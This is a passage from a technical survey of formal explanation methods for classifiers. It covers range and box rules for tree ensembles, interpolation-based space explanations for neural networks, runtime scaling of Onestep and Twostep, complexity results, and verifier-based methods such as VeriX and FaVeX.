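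If a counterexample differs from the instance in several features, the box can exclude it by narrowing its range in any one of them. The first solver searches all these choices at once and finds the combination that loses the least volume. It maximises the logarithm of the volume, which turns the product of the widths into a sum that solvers can handle.

For trees, the loop always ends because there are finitely many split points. With a linear SVM, it might never end, because each counterexample could be followed by another slightly closer to the boundary. Even for trees, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals per feature.

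Izza and colleagues encoded the first solver's problem in two ways as MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy some logical constraints and maximises the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. One encoding has a variable for every possible interval of a feature. The other adds variables for the lower and upper ends, so that a single short constraint can exclude a counterexample. They also rewrote the second encoding as an integer program. They explained 25 instances per dataset, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The table gives averages for seven of their twelve random forests, and its times are for the integer program.

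| Dataset | Coverage, ordinary ranges | Coverage, largest box | Rounds | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (ann-thyroid) | 2.59% | 8.94% | 7.3 | 0.41 | 2.19 |
| Appendicitis | 5.30% | 18.44% | 62.7 | 0.16 | 97.23 |
| Banknote | 11.84% | 24.11% | 8.3 | 0.12 | 20.98 |
| Liver disorders (bupa) | 0.39% | 4.20% | 18.6 | 0.15 | 13.02 |
| Car | 52.42% | 53.61% | 1.9 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
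| Iris | 9.65% | 9.85% | 8.1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Wine | 1.51% | 3.49% | 140.7 | 0.27 | 196.06 |

The largest boxes covered at least twice as much as ordinary range explanations on six of the twelve datasets. On the Iris and car data, the ordinary explanations were close to the best possible. For one instance in the ecoli data, the largest box had about 6,350 times the volume of the ordinary one.

The integer program finished on all 300 instances and took about 33 seconds on average. MaxSAT ran out of time on 68 instances with the first encoding and 34 with the second. For boosted trees, the integer program averaged about 12 seconds, and coverage on the thyroid data rose from 1.34% to 17.77%.

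These figures are shares of the domain, so they do not measure how many real inputs the rules cover. Izza and colleagues also define a size based on the training data, calculated by multiplying the shares of examples that fall in each range. This treats the features as independent, so the result can still differ from the share of examples in the box.

By definition, the features in a range explanation must form an abductive explanation, but the search only looks for the largest sufficient box. That box may use an unnecessary feature, as the running example showed. The average number of features rose slightly on four of the twelve datasets, although it fell from 11.2 to 4.3 on the wine data.

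Sampling is another way to look for large boxes. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) accepts a box if it passes a statistical test of purity, the share of inputs in the box that meet the required condition. With a target of 99%, boxes that passed had a purity close to 99.99%, so they were smaller than the target allowed. As with Anchors, an accepted box can still contain counterexamples.

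### Rules that are not boxes

Even the largest boxes covered less than 10% of the domain on six of the twelve random-forest datasets, partly because of their shape. In the running example, class + takes up exactly half of the domain, but the largest box covers only 14.8% because the boundary is a sloping plane, which a box can touch only at one corner.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow a rule to be any formula that guarantees the class, including formulas that relate features to one another, such as "age plus half the cholesterol level is at least 170". They call these rules space explanations and compute them by Craig interpolation.

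This technique starts from two sets of constraints, A and B, that contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share. Here, A fixes every feature at the instance's value, and B describes an input that receives another class. A and B share only the features, so the interpolant constrains only features. It covers the instance because it follows from A, and it covers no counterexample because it contradicts B. The solver derives the interpolant from the proof that A and B contradict each other, so one call is enough.

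In the running example, A implies that 2·f1 + f2 − f3 equals 2.4, while B requires it to be less than 1. Any threshold t from 1 to 2.4 therefore gives a valid interpolant:

2·f1 + f2 − f3 ≥ t

Labbaf and colleagues use several interpolation algorithms. For this proof, their "strong", "mid" and "weak" algorithms would give thresholds of 2.4, 1.7 and 1. A weaker formula constrains the input less, so it covers more. With t = 1, the rule covers all of class +, more than three times as much as the largest box. But this rule is just the SVM's own formula, so the reader learns nothing new from it about how the classifier works.

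The main experiment used heart-attack risk data from 303 patients, with 13 features, and a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The table gives averages per explanation, and its space explanations come from the weak algorithm. A term is a single equation or inequality.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
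| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation from the instance | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Space explanation from the ranges | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

The space explanations were about 13 times as fast to compute as the ranges but had more than five times as many terms. The speed comparison depends on how the team computed the ranges. They wrote their own stepwise version with the network verifier Marabou and strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each range. They did not test Onestep, and their ranges may not have been maximal.

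Space explanations computed from the instance covered some inputs that the corresponding range rules missed, and missed some that the rules covered. But a space explanation computed from a finished range rule contains that rule, and in the experiment it was always strictly larger than the rule.

Kolárik and colleagues also compare the shapes on a small network with three features, each from 0 to 4, at the instance (1, 1, 3). Their range rule, "x1 is at least 1 and x3 is at least 3", is a box that covers 19% of the domain, while their space explanation, x1 + x3 ≥ 4, covers 50%. But the box is not maximal, because the range for x3 can extend down to 2, which doubles the coverage to 37.5%. Much of the gap here therefore comes from stopping the widening early, not from the shape of the box.

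### Shortening the formulas

The length of a space explanation seems to depend mainly on the network. In three examples, the number of terms matches the number of hidden neurons plus the number of other classes. Explanations had 51 terms for the heart network, which has 50 hidden neurons and one other class, about 46 for an obesity-level network with 40 hidden neurons and six other classes, and 209 for an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons and nine other classes. This suggests that the formulas largely follow the structure of the network, so larger networks would have longer explanations.

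Labbaf and colleagues shorten the formulas by removing terms that the proof doesn't need. This also makes the explanation cover at least as much as before, because there are fewer conditions to meet. They tried a quick reduction, which may leave unnecessary terms, and a full one, which continues until no term can go. These are the results for the weak algorithm, with a limit of two hours for each dataset:

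| Dataset | Terms (seconds), no reduction | Terms (seconds), quick | Terms (seconds), full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 51.0 (0.04) | 38.8 (0.56) | 6.4 (7.95) |
| Obesity | 46.1 (0.30) | 41.7 (35.37) | timed out |
| MNIST | 209.0 (10.42) | timed out | timed out |

On the heart data, even the quick reduction took slightly longer than computing ranges. Full reduction produced formulas with fewer terms than the range rules but took 15 times as long. With the strong algorithm, it left only 3.8 terms on average and took 16.77 seconds. These formulas are also harder to read than range rules with the same number of terms, because a term in a space explanation can combine all 13 features, while a term in a range rule limits only one.

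The explanation also depends on the choice of algorithm. The algorithm with the strictest requirements left every feature fixed at the instance's value, so its explanation covered only that instance. The algorithm with the weakest requirements produced formulas averaging 67,331 terms on MNIST.

Another option is to widen only a few chosen features and keep the rest fixed. For pairs of features in the heart data, full reduction left 9.4 terms and took 2.52 seconds. One explanation shows that the network predicts a high risk when age is high and blood pressure is low, with a diagonal boundary between the classes. It describes the relationship between the two features well, but only for patients who match the instance on the other eleven features.

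Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that more general explanations are often harder to read. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026), uses geometric methods to make them easier to interpret. For example, if the input is an image, one can show the point in the explanation closest to a completely black image. Pixels that are much darker at that point than in the original can vary more.

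Labbaf and colleagues also compared how the running times of space explanations and VeriX scale. VeriX finds explanations with fixed values, so only the growth in running time is comparable. They resized MNIST images to between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels and used networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. VeriX slowed down sharply as the images grew, because it makes one solver call per pixel, while the time for a space explanation stayed relatively stable. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, space explanations slowed down more than VeriX did. Labbaf and colleagues think this is because their solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

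## Running time, number of features and dataset size

Rocha Filho and colleagues appear to have published the only running times for Onestep and Twostep, from the same experiment in which they measured coverage. The twelve datasets have 4 to 34 features and 150 to 1,372 instances, and each network has one hidden layer with as many neurons as features. Their Python programs solve each LP or MILP with CPLEX, through its modelling library, DOcplex. The table gives the average time per explanation in seconds, with p = 0.75 for Twostep.

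| Dataset | Features | Instances | SVM, Onestep | SVM, Twostep | Network, Onestep | Network, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 748 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| User knowledge | 5 | 403 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 310 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
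| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Climate model crashes | 18 | 540 | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Parkinson's | 22 | 195 | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 0.087 | 0.134 | 1.70 | 3.42 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 0.099 | 0.148 | 1.94 | 4.95 |

The slowest combination took only about five seconds per rule. Explaining a network took roughly 9 to 33 times as long as explaining an SVM for the same dataset, and the gap was widest where there were the most features.

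### Counting the solver calls

If a classifier has n features and the explanation keeps k of them, the deletion algorithm makes n calls. Widening then takes two calls per kept feature with Onestep, for a total of n + 2k, and four with Twostep, for a total of n + 4k.

For the diabetes patient whose rule uses only glucose and BMI, Onestep needs 12 calls and Twostep needs 16. Longer explanations take many more calls. In their 2024 study of SVMs with a reject option, Rocha Filho and colleagues found that explanations for one class of the breast cancer data kept about 22 of the 30 features. An explanation of that length would take 74 calls with Onestep and 118 with Twostep.

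Since k cannot exceed n, Onestep needs at most 3n calls and Twostep at most 5n. If the share of features kept stays about the same, the number of calls grows in proportion to n, so any faster growth in running time must come from individual calls taking longer.

### Growth with the number of features

One way to summarise the growth is to suppose that the running time is proportional to nᵃ and solve for the exponent a. If the time rises from t₁ to t₂ as the number of features rises from n₁ to n₂, then

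a = ln(t₂/t₁) / ln(n₂/n₁)

The exponents below come from the average times above. An exponent of 1 means doubling the number of features doubles the time, and 2 means it quadruples the time. For example, going from Iris to ionosphere with Onestep on SVMs gives an exponent of ln(0.099/0.017) / ln(34/4), or about 0.8.

| Method | Exponent, 4 to 34 features | Exponent, 13 to 34 features |
|---|---|---|
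| SVM, Onestep | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SVM, Twostep | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Network, Onestep | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Network, Twostep | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The second column leaves out the smallest problems and starts from the wine data. Its exponents are higher, probably because every explanation needs a fixed amount of time for setup, such as building the constraints in Python and starting the solver. With few features, this setup time makes up most of the total and hides part of the growth. For example, an explanation for the Iris network took 0.16 seconds, even though the network has only four hidden neurons and therefore at most 16 on/off patterns, which a solver can check almost instantly.

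Overhead also accounts for nearly all the time on the SVMs. With the slack formula, computing a rule for 34 features takes a few hundred arithmetic operations, which take a computer far less than a millisecond. The SVM times therefore reflect the use of a general-purpose solver, and a program written for linear SVMs could be much faster.

For networks, the exponents reflect the effects of both more features and more neurons, because datasets with more features also got networks with more neurons. For example, the Iris network has 28 weights and the ionosphere network has 1,224. The experiment cannot separate the extra time due to features from the extra time due to neurons.

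The number of classes also varied. Diabetes has eight features and glass has nine. Their SVMs both separate two classes and took almost the same time. With Onestep, the glass network took about 30% longer than the diabetes network. It has one more neuron, and it distinguishes six classes instead of two, which adds four binary variables to each MILP.

The exponents are a poor basis for predicting running times on larger problems. On a similar network with 100 features and 100 hidden neurons, Twostep would take about 24 seconds if the exponent is 1.5 and about 44 seconds if it is 2. But the times for the Parkinson's and ionosphere networks also fit exponential growth of about 11% per feature, which would mean almost an hour and a half. Twelve datasets with at most 34 features are not enough to tell which estimate is closest.

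### The cost of finding the features

Onestep and Twostep take a finished abductive explanation as input. Rocha Filho and colleagues do not state whether their running times include finding that explanation, but the SVM results give some indication.

Twostep makes twice as many calls as Onestep to widen the ranges. For an SVM, all these calls are LPs of about the same size, so the extra time that Twostep takes should roughly equal the time for one pass over the features. Onestep makes only one pass. If we subtract the time for one pass from Onestep's total, what remains is the time spent on everything except widening. Here is the calculation for six of the datasets, in milliseconds:

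| Dataset | Features | Onestep, total | One pass | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Glass | 9 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Wine | 13 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| Parkinson's | 22 | 52 | 21 | 31 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 87 | 47 | 40 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 99 | 49 | 50 |

The remainder grows by about 1.3 milliseconds for each additional feature. The deletion algorithm would produce this pattern, since it solves one LP per feature. The time per LP is also consistent with that rate. If the breast cancer explanations keep about 22 features, one pass solves 44 LPs in 47 milliseconds, or about 1.1 milliseconds each.

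The times therefore probably include the search for the features. The evidence is indirect, because setting up the constraints may also take longer with more features. If the times don't include the search, computing an explanation takes longer in total than the first table shows, though probably not much longer for an SVM.

### Why Twostep slows down more on networks

On SVMs, Twostep took between 7% and 56% longer than Onestep. The number of calls each method makes can explain this gap. If the times include the search for the features, Twostep makes at most 67% more calls than Onestep, and it reaches that limit only when the explanation keeps every feature. Fixed overhead further reduces the relative difference in running time.

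On the larger networks, the increase was too big to explain in this way. These are the average times in seconds for different values of p, the share of each possible widening that Twostep keeps on its first pass:

| Classifier | Onestep | Twostep, p = 0.25 | Twostep, p = 0.5 | Twostep, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, network | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Parkinson's, network | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
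| Breast cancer, network | 1.70 | 3.02 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Ionosphere, network | 1.94 | 4.02 | 4.55 | 4.95 |
| Ionosphere, SVM | 0.099 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

On the ionosphere network, Twostep took more than twice as long as Onestep for every value of p. If these times exclude the search for the features, Twostep made exactly twice as many calls, so its calls must have been harder on average than Onestep's.

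Rocha Filho and colleagues attribute the slowdown to Twostep's additional steps, and the smaller slowdown on SVMs to the simplicity of LPs. Another probable cause is that Twostep's second pass fixes fewer of the other features during each call. When Onestep widens the first feature of a 20-feature rule, the other 19 are fixed at single values. For the second feature, 18 are still fixed, and the average over the whole pass is 9.5. On Twostep's second pass, none is fixed, because every feature already has at least a partial range. This leaves more neurons unstable, so the solver has more cases to examine.

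The effect of p supports this account. A larger p generally leaves wider ranges after the first pass, which should make the second pass harder. Times rise with p for the three largest networks but not for the ionosphere SVM, where a wider range changes only the numbers in an LP and adds no cases.

The coverage gain that the study highlights, for the glass network with p = 0.25, came with a 55.65% increase in computation time, from about 0.34 to 0.52 seconds. The largest increase was about 156%, for the ionosphere network, where Twostep's rules covered no more instances of the dataset than Onestep's. Even this increase added only three seconds per explanation.

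### Timings of the feature search alone

Several studies have timed the search for features without the widening. The reject-option study, which used the solver CBC, extends the SVM results to 60 features, with one LP per feature for accepted instances. These are the average times for class −:

| Dataset | Features | Instances | Seconds | Milliseconds per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | 0.04 | 10 |
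| Vertebral column | 6 | 310 | 0.07 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 0.10 | 13 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 0.17 | 13 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 0.42 | 14 |
| Sonar | 60 | 208 | 0.86 | 14 |

The time per feature barely changes, so the total time grows almost in proportion to the number of features. This agrees with the 2026 results and makes it more likely that the pattern holds beyond 34 features.

However, each LP took about ten times as long as in the 2026 experiment. For the breast cancer data, finding the features with CBC took almost five times as long as the whole of Onestep with CPLEX. The two studies used different classifiers and software, and the way a program passes problems to its solver can affect running time as much as the solver's speed does. Absolute times from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

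In their 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found that the choice of solver made a similar difference for neural networks. They compared CPLEX with SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. On the backache data, CPLEX took 0.85 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation, while Yices2, the fastest SMT solver they tried, took 5.08 seconds. On the cleve data, the longest search took 0.60 seconds with CPLEX and 60.74 seconds with Yices2.

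Separating the effect of features from that of neurons requires keeping the network's size fixed. Carvalho and colleagues came close in their comparison of encodings. All their networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and only the number of inputs and classes changed. Ignatiev and colleagues had used the same twelve datasets in 2018, but with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The table gives the average times in seconds for five datasets. Both columns use CPLEX and the encoding with indicator constraints.

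| Dataset | Features | One hidden layer (2018) | Two hidden layers (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Australian credit | 14 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Spect | 22 | 0.07 | 2.64 |
| Auto | 25 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Backache | 32 | 0.85 | 11.44 |

With two hidden layers, the growth exponent depends almost entirely on which datasets we compare. It is about 1.1 from glass to auto and about 3 from glass to backache. The spect data have fewer features than the auto data but took more than three times as long. The number of features determines how many tests the deletion algorithm makes, but for a network it is a poor predictor of how hard each test is.

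Running times also varied widely between instances of the same dataset. For the backache data, the standard deviation in the 2025 study was 10.3 seconds, nearly as large as the average. In the 2018 study, each explanation for these data took between 0.14 and 2.75 seconds.

The two columns differ in more than the number of layers, because the studies trained their networks separately and handled whole-number features differently. The slicing experiments of Queiroz and colleagues are a better test of the effect of depth. Without slicing, adding a third hidden layer multiplied the total time by 3.5 on the hepatitis data and by 6.7 on the glass data. The networks that Rocha Filho and colleagues used to time Onestep and Twostep all had one hidden layer, so their results cannot show how depth affects the running time of either method.

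### Dataset size

The Iris, blood transfusion and banknote datasets all have four features, but the largest has nine times as many instances as the smallest. Onestep took 0.017, 0.014 and 0.017 seconds on their SVMs and 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 seconds on their networks. In the reject-option study, running time also did not depend on dataset size. The slowest dataset, sonar, has 208 instances, while the diabetes dataset has 768 and took about an eighth as long.

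The reason is that a trained linear SVM does not keep its training data. Training combines the support vectors s₁ to s_N, with their weights a₁ to a_N, into a single weight for each feature:

a₁·(s₁·x) + … + a_N·(s_N·x) + b = (a₁·s₁ + … + a_N·s_N)·x + b = w·x + b

A linear classifier with four features has four weights and a bias, whether it was trained on 100 examples or a million. Each LP has four variables, their limits and one inequality for the change of class. The size of a ReLU network is set by its layers, so it doesn't depend on the number of training examples either.

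The experiment tests this only on small datasets. Rocha Filho and colleagues trained on a quarter of the data, so the training sets for these three problems contained about 37 to 343 examples. The formula makes a larger test unnecessary for linear SVMs, but more data could still change a network's weights in ways that make the MILPs easier or harder, even if the number of neurons stays the same.

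#### More instances to explain

The size of the dataset does not affect the time to compute one rule, but it does affect the total time to compute a rule for every instance. With Onestep on the SVM, explaining the 1,029 banknote instances outside the training set takes about 17 seconds, and explaining the 113 Iris instances takes about 2 seconds. For the ionosphere network, Twostep needs about 22 minutes for 264 instances. At that speed, a million instances would take 57 days on one computer. Because the explanations are independent, dividing the work among 100 computers would reduce this to about 14 hours.

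An explainer could also save time by reusing rules that the solver has already proved sufficient, since such a rule guarantees the class of every instance that satisfies it. But the rule may include a feature that a new instance does not need. In the running example, the rule "f1 is at least 0.6 and f2 is at least 0.8" covers the input (1, 1, 0), for which fixing f1 alone is sufficient. Reuse would also save little on datasets with many features, where most rules cover only their own instance.

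Some computation is done only once per model, so its share of the total time shrinks as more instances are explained. Carvalho and colleagues took between 2.7 and 6.9 seconds to build the constraints for a network, including the bounds on its neurons. This was longer than the average time to explain an instance on all but one of their datasets.

The number of instances can also affect an experiment's results. Ignatiev and colleagues set a limit of 30 minutes per dataset, which allowed an average of 11 seconds per instance for the smallest dataset (164 instances) but only 2.6 seconds for the largest (691 instances). A method could therefore fail on a larger dataset even if its explanations were no harder to compute. Carvalho and colleagues kept their networks small because they explained every instance, and they suggest explaining only a sample in future so that they can use larger networks.

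#### More support vectors

For SVMs with polynomial or RBF kernels, the size of the training set can affect the time needed to compute a single rule. These classifiers must keep all their support vectors because they cannot combine them into one weight per feature. *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2013) explains that the number of support vectors determines both the memory a kernel SVM needs and the time it takes to classify an input. When the classes overlap, every training example the SVM misclassifies is a support vector, so a training error of 10% means that at least 10% of the examples are support vectors.

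Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, calculated that as the training set grows, the share of examples that become support vectors approaches twice the Bayes risk for the RBF kernel and the L1-SVM, a common form of SVM. The Bayes risk is the error rate of the best possible classifier. For a least-squares SVM, the share approaches 100%. A longer article with the same title concludes that on noisy problems the number of support vectors should grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

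If the best possible classifier makes errors on 5% of inputs, an L1-SVM with an RBF kernel would keep about 10% of its training examples as support vectors, or roughly 100 out of 1,000 and 10,000 out of 100,000. Ranzato and Zanella's method bounds the score in time proportional to the number of support vectors, so each test of a rule would take about 100 times as long with the larger training set, though the number of tests would not change.

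One can limit this growth during training. *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* describes an algorithm that adds at most one support vector per iteration, so stopping after 500 iterations leaves at most 500 support vectors. Like the training penalties for networks, this changes the resulting classifier.

#### Larger models

Rocha Filho and colleagues based the number of neurons on the number of features alone. Their banknote network therefore has four hidden neurons, the same as their Iris network, although it was trained on about nine times as many examples. The nearly equal explanation times for these two networks show only that more data does not add time when the network stays the same size. People often add neurons or layers when they have more data, which gives each MILP more binary variables and can sharply increase the time for every explanation.

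## Worst-case difficulty and larger networks

Rocha Filho and colleagues computed ranges for networks with at most 34 hidden neurons, while a network that recognises images can have hundreds of thousands. No algorithm is likely to be fast enough for every network that large, because even testing a single rule is hard in the worst case. Researchers who explain image networks use faster verifiers than a general MILP solver, and most also accept a weaker guarantee.

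### Complexity classes for networks

A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

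For ReLU networks, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. If the set is not sufficient, a counterexample exists, but its coordinates might take too many digits to serve as a short proof. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) therefore uses the on/off setting of every ReLU as the proof, an idea from earlier work on network verification. With these settings fixed, the network is linear, and solving one linear program shows whether they allow a counterexample.

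The problem is as hard as any other in coNP because a ReLU network can imitate a logical formula. If the inputs are 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and these two operations are enough to build any formula. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no logical meaning, so the construction adds neurons that detect them by computing

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. If it differs from 0 for any feature, the network outputs the instance's class. Every counterexample is therefore an assignment of true and false that makes the formula false. The empty set of features is sufficient exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether this holds is a standard coNP-complete problem.

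Using ranges instead of fixed values does not make the check harder in this sense, because ranges only add linear constraints to the LP. The deletion algorithm needs one check per feature to find a subset-minimal set, and binary search needs a moderate number of further checks to find each end of a range. In theory, then, computing a range explanation takes a manageable number of hard checks.

Finding a smallest explanation is harder still. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that every input matching the instance on those features gets the same class. One could guess the set, but checking the guess is itself coNP-complete. Problems with this structure make up the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which most researchers believe is strictly larger than NP and coNP. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for networks with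 yes/no inputs, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended the result to continuous inputs.

The proof starts from a known Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem about formulas such as

(a and b) or (a and not b) or (a and c)

The problem is to decide whether k of the conditions in the last bracket are enough to make the whole formula true. Here a alone is enough, because one of the first two brackets is then true whatever b is. An explanation could also fix b, which the original problem does not allow. To keep this from helping, the proof uses k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own b, and requires all the copies to be true. An explanation with k features cannot fix b in every copy, so in at least one copy it can use only a and c.

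It is also Σ₂ᴾ-hard to guarantee a set at most nᵃ times as large as the smallest, for any a below ½. If each free feature can take only one alternative value, finding a smallest set is still NP-complete, even though checking a set then takes a single run of the network.

All these results concern the hardest networks of each size and do not predict the time for any particular network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the limits do not apply directly to the running time of heuristic methods. Even a very large network can be easy to check if nearly all its neurons are stable, while a much smaller one with many unstable neurons can exceed the solver's time limit. The theory does predict that every exact method will be slow on some networks, unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. Better engineering can raise the network size at which time limits become a problem, but it cannot eliminate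 the problem.

### Limiting how far free features can move

Most work on image networks changes the definition of sufficiency. Free features no longer range over the whole domain but stay within a fixed distance of the instance's values. The papers write ε for this distance, but r avoids confusion with the safety margin. A set of features is then sufficient if

for every x in the domain: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in the set, and |xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ r for every other feature j, then κ(x) = κ(v)

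Every set that is sufficient over the whole domain meets this condition, but the converse is not true. In the running example, with the score 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 and the instance (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), fixing f1 alone is not sufficient over the whole domain, because (0.9, 0, 1) is a counterexample. With r = 0.5, f2 cannot fall below 0.3 and f3 cannot rise above 0.7, so the score is at least 0.4 and {f1} is sufficient. With r = 0.1, the score is at least 1.0 even when all three features are free, so the explanation is the empty set.

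A feature's absence from such an explanation therefore means only that small changes to it don't change the prediction. The explanation's length depends largely on r. If the network's prediction is stable within r, the explanation contains no features.

A range rule restricts the features it names to intervals and leaves the others unrestricted. A distance-restricted explanation instead restricts every feature, fixing those it names at single values and confining the others to intervals of width at most 2r.

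For images, these intervals can be very narrow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses r = 0.01 for MNIST digits and traffic signs and r = 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the guarantee for CIFAR-10 would cover no other 8-bit image. De Palma and colleagues use r up to 0.25 for MNIST, or about 64 brightness steps, which is a much more demanding test.

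Even the weaker guarantee can expose unreliable explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* applied it to 100 images from each dataset and found that the features chosen by Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

The restriction saves time because narrow ranges stabilise neurons. In the earlier two-neuron network, the score is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.3, and the sums at the instance (0.9, 0.2) are 0.7 and 0.1. With r = 0.04, the first sum stays between 0.62 and 0.78 and the second between 0.02 and 0.18, so both neurons are always on and the check needs no binary variables. The complexity results still hold with a distance limit, because the proof for the restricted case uses an r greater than 1, which allows the whole domain.

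Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, prove a different guarantee. If only the listed features change, by up to a set distance, the network will not score one chosen alternative, such as "60 kph" for a stop sign, above its original prediction. This does not show that the listed features are sufficient for the prediction.

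### Specialised verifiers, VeriX and VeriX+

Specialised verifiers exploit a network's layered structure, which a general MILP solver treats like any other set of constraints. They bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which track dependencies between neurons much as affine forms do for kernel SVMs. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases and bounds each separately. Meanwhile, it searches for a counterexample by using the network's gradients to find the direction that reduces the lead of the instance's class fastest.

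The verifier that De Palma and colleagues used can process up to 2,000 such cases at once on a graphics processor. Given unlimited time, it is exact, like a MILP solver. On their smallest networks, however, the team found it faster to call a MILP solver as soon as the quick bounds failed than to split ReLUs.

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) runs the deletion algorithm with the network verifier Marabou and frees one pixel at a time. VeriX+ (2024) tests pixels in a better order and in blocks. Both give subset-minimal explanations within r if every test finishes. According to De Palma and colleagues, this has been possible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

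### Merging similar neurons

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for each check by shrinking the network. It removes neurons that behave similarly within the ranges being tested and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval that contains every value it could take. The smaller network outputs an interval for each class instead of a number, and these intervals contain the original network's outputs. If the lowest value for the instance's class is at least as high as the highest value for every other class, the feature being tested is safe to free in the original network too.

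The two-neuron network illustrates this. Suppose we fix x1 at 0.9, let x2 move by up to 0.5 from 0.2, and remove the second neuron. Since x2 lies between 0 and 0.7, the removed neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.6. The first neuron outputs at least 0.2, so the score is at least 2·0.2 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.1, and one neuron is enough to prove that x2 can be free.

If x2 can take any value in its domain, the proof fails. At x2 = 0.9 the first neuron outputs 0, and the smaller network allows a score of −0.3. The method then runs the original network on this input and gets a score of 0.5, so the counterexample is false. It puts some of the removed neurons back and tries the proof again. If the original network had changed class, x2 would have stayed in the explanation.

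The experiments began with 10% of the neurons and added another 10% after each inconclusive test. The MNIST network had layers of 200 neurons, and the other two had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. The table gives the average time in seconds and the average number of pixels still in the explanation when the search stopped at a time limit.

| Dataset | Seconds, original network | Seconds, with merging | Time limit, seconds | Pixels at limit, original | Pixels at limit, with merging |
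|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Merging reduced the time by 36% to 56%. A user can also stop early, because the features that remain at any point are sufficient for the original network.

The method's final explanation is provably subset-minimal and identical to the one the ordinary deletion algorithm would find, provided that the check is exact once all the neurons are restored. The verifier used in the experiments encloses the network's outputs in a set that may include outputs the network cannot produce, and two of the three networks use sigmoid neurons, whose curve a MILP cannot express exactly. A check can therefore be inconclusive and leave an unnecessary feature in the explanation.

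### FaVeX

FaVeX, the algorithm that De Palma and colleagues introduced in December 2025, reduces the computation needed for a long series of similar checks in three ways.

First, it tests pixels in blocks, as VeriX+ does, but switches permanently to single pixels once a test of one pixel fails. The least harmful pixels come first in the order, so after that point long runs of removable pixels are rare and most block tests would fail.

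Second, it saves the on/off cases from one check and starts the next check from them. Consecutive checks usually differ in only one pixel, so the same splits often work again.

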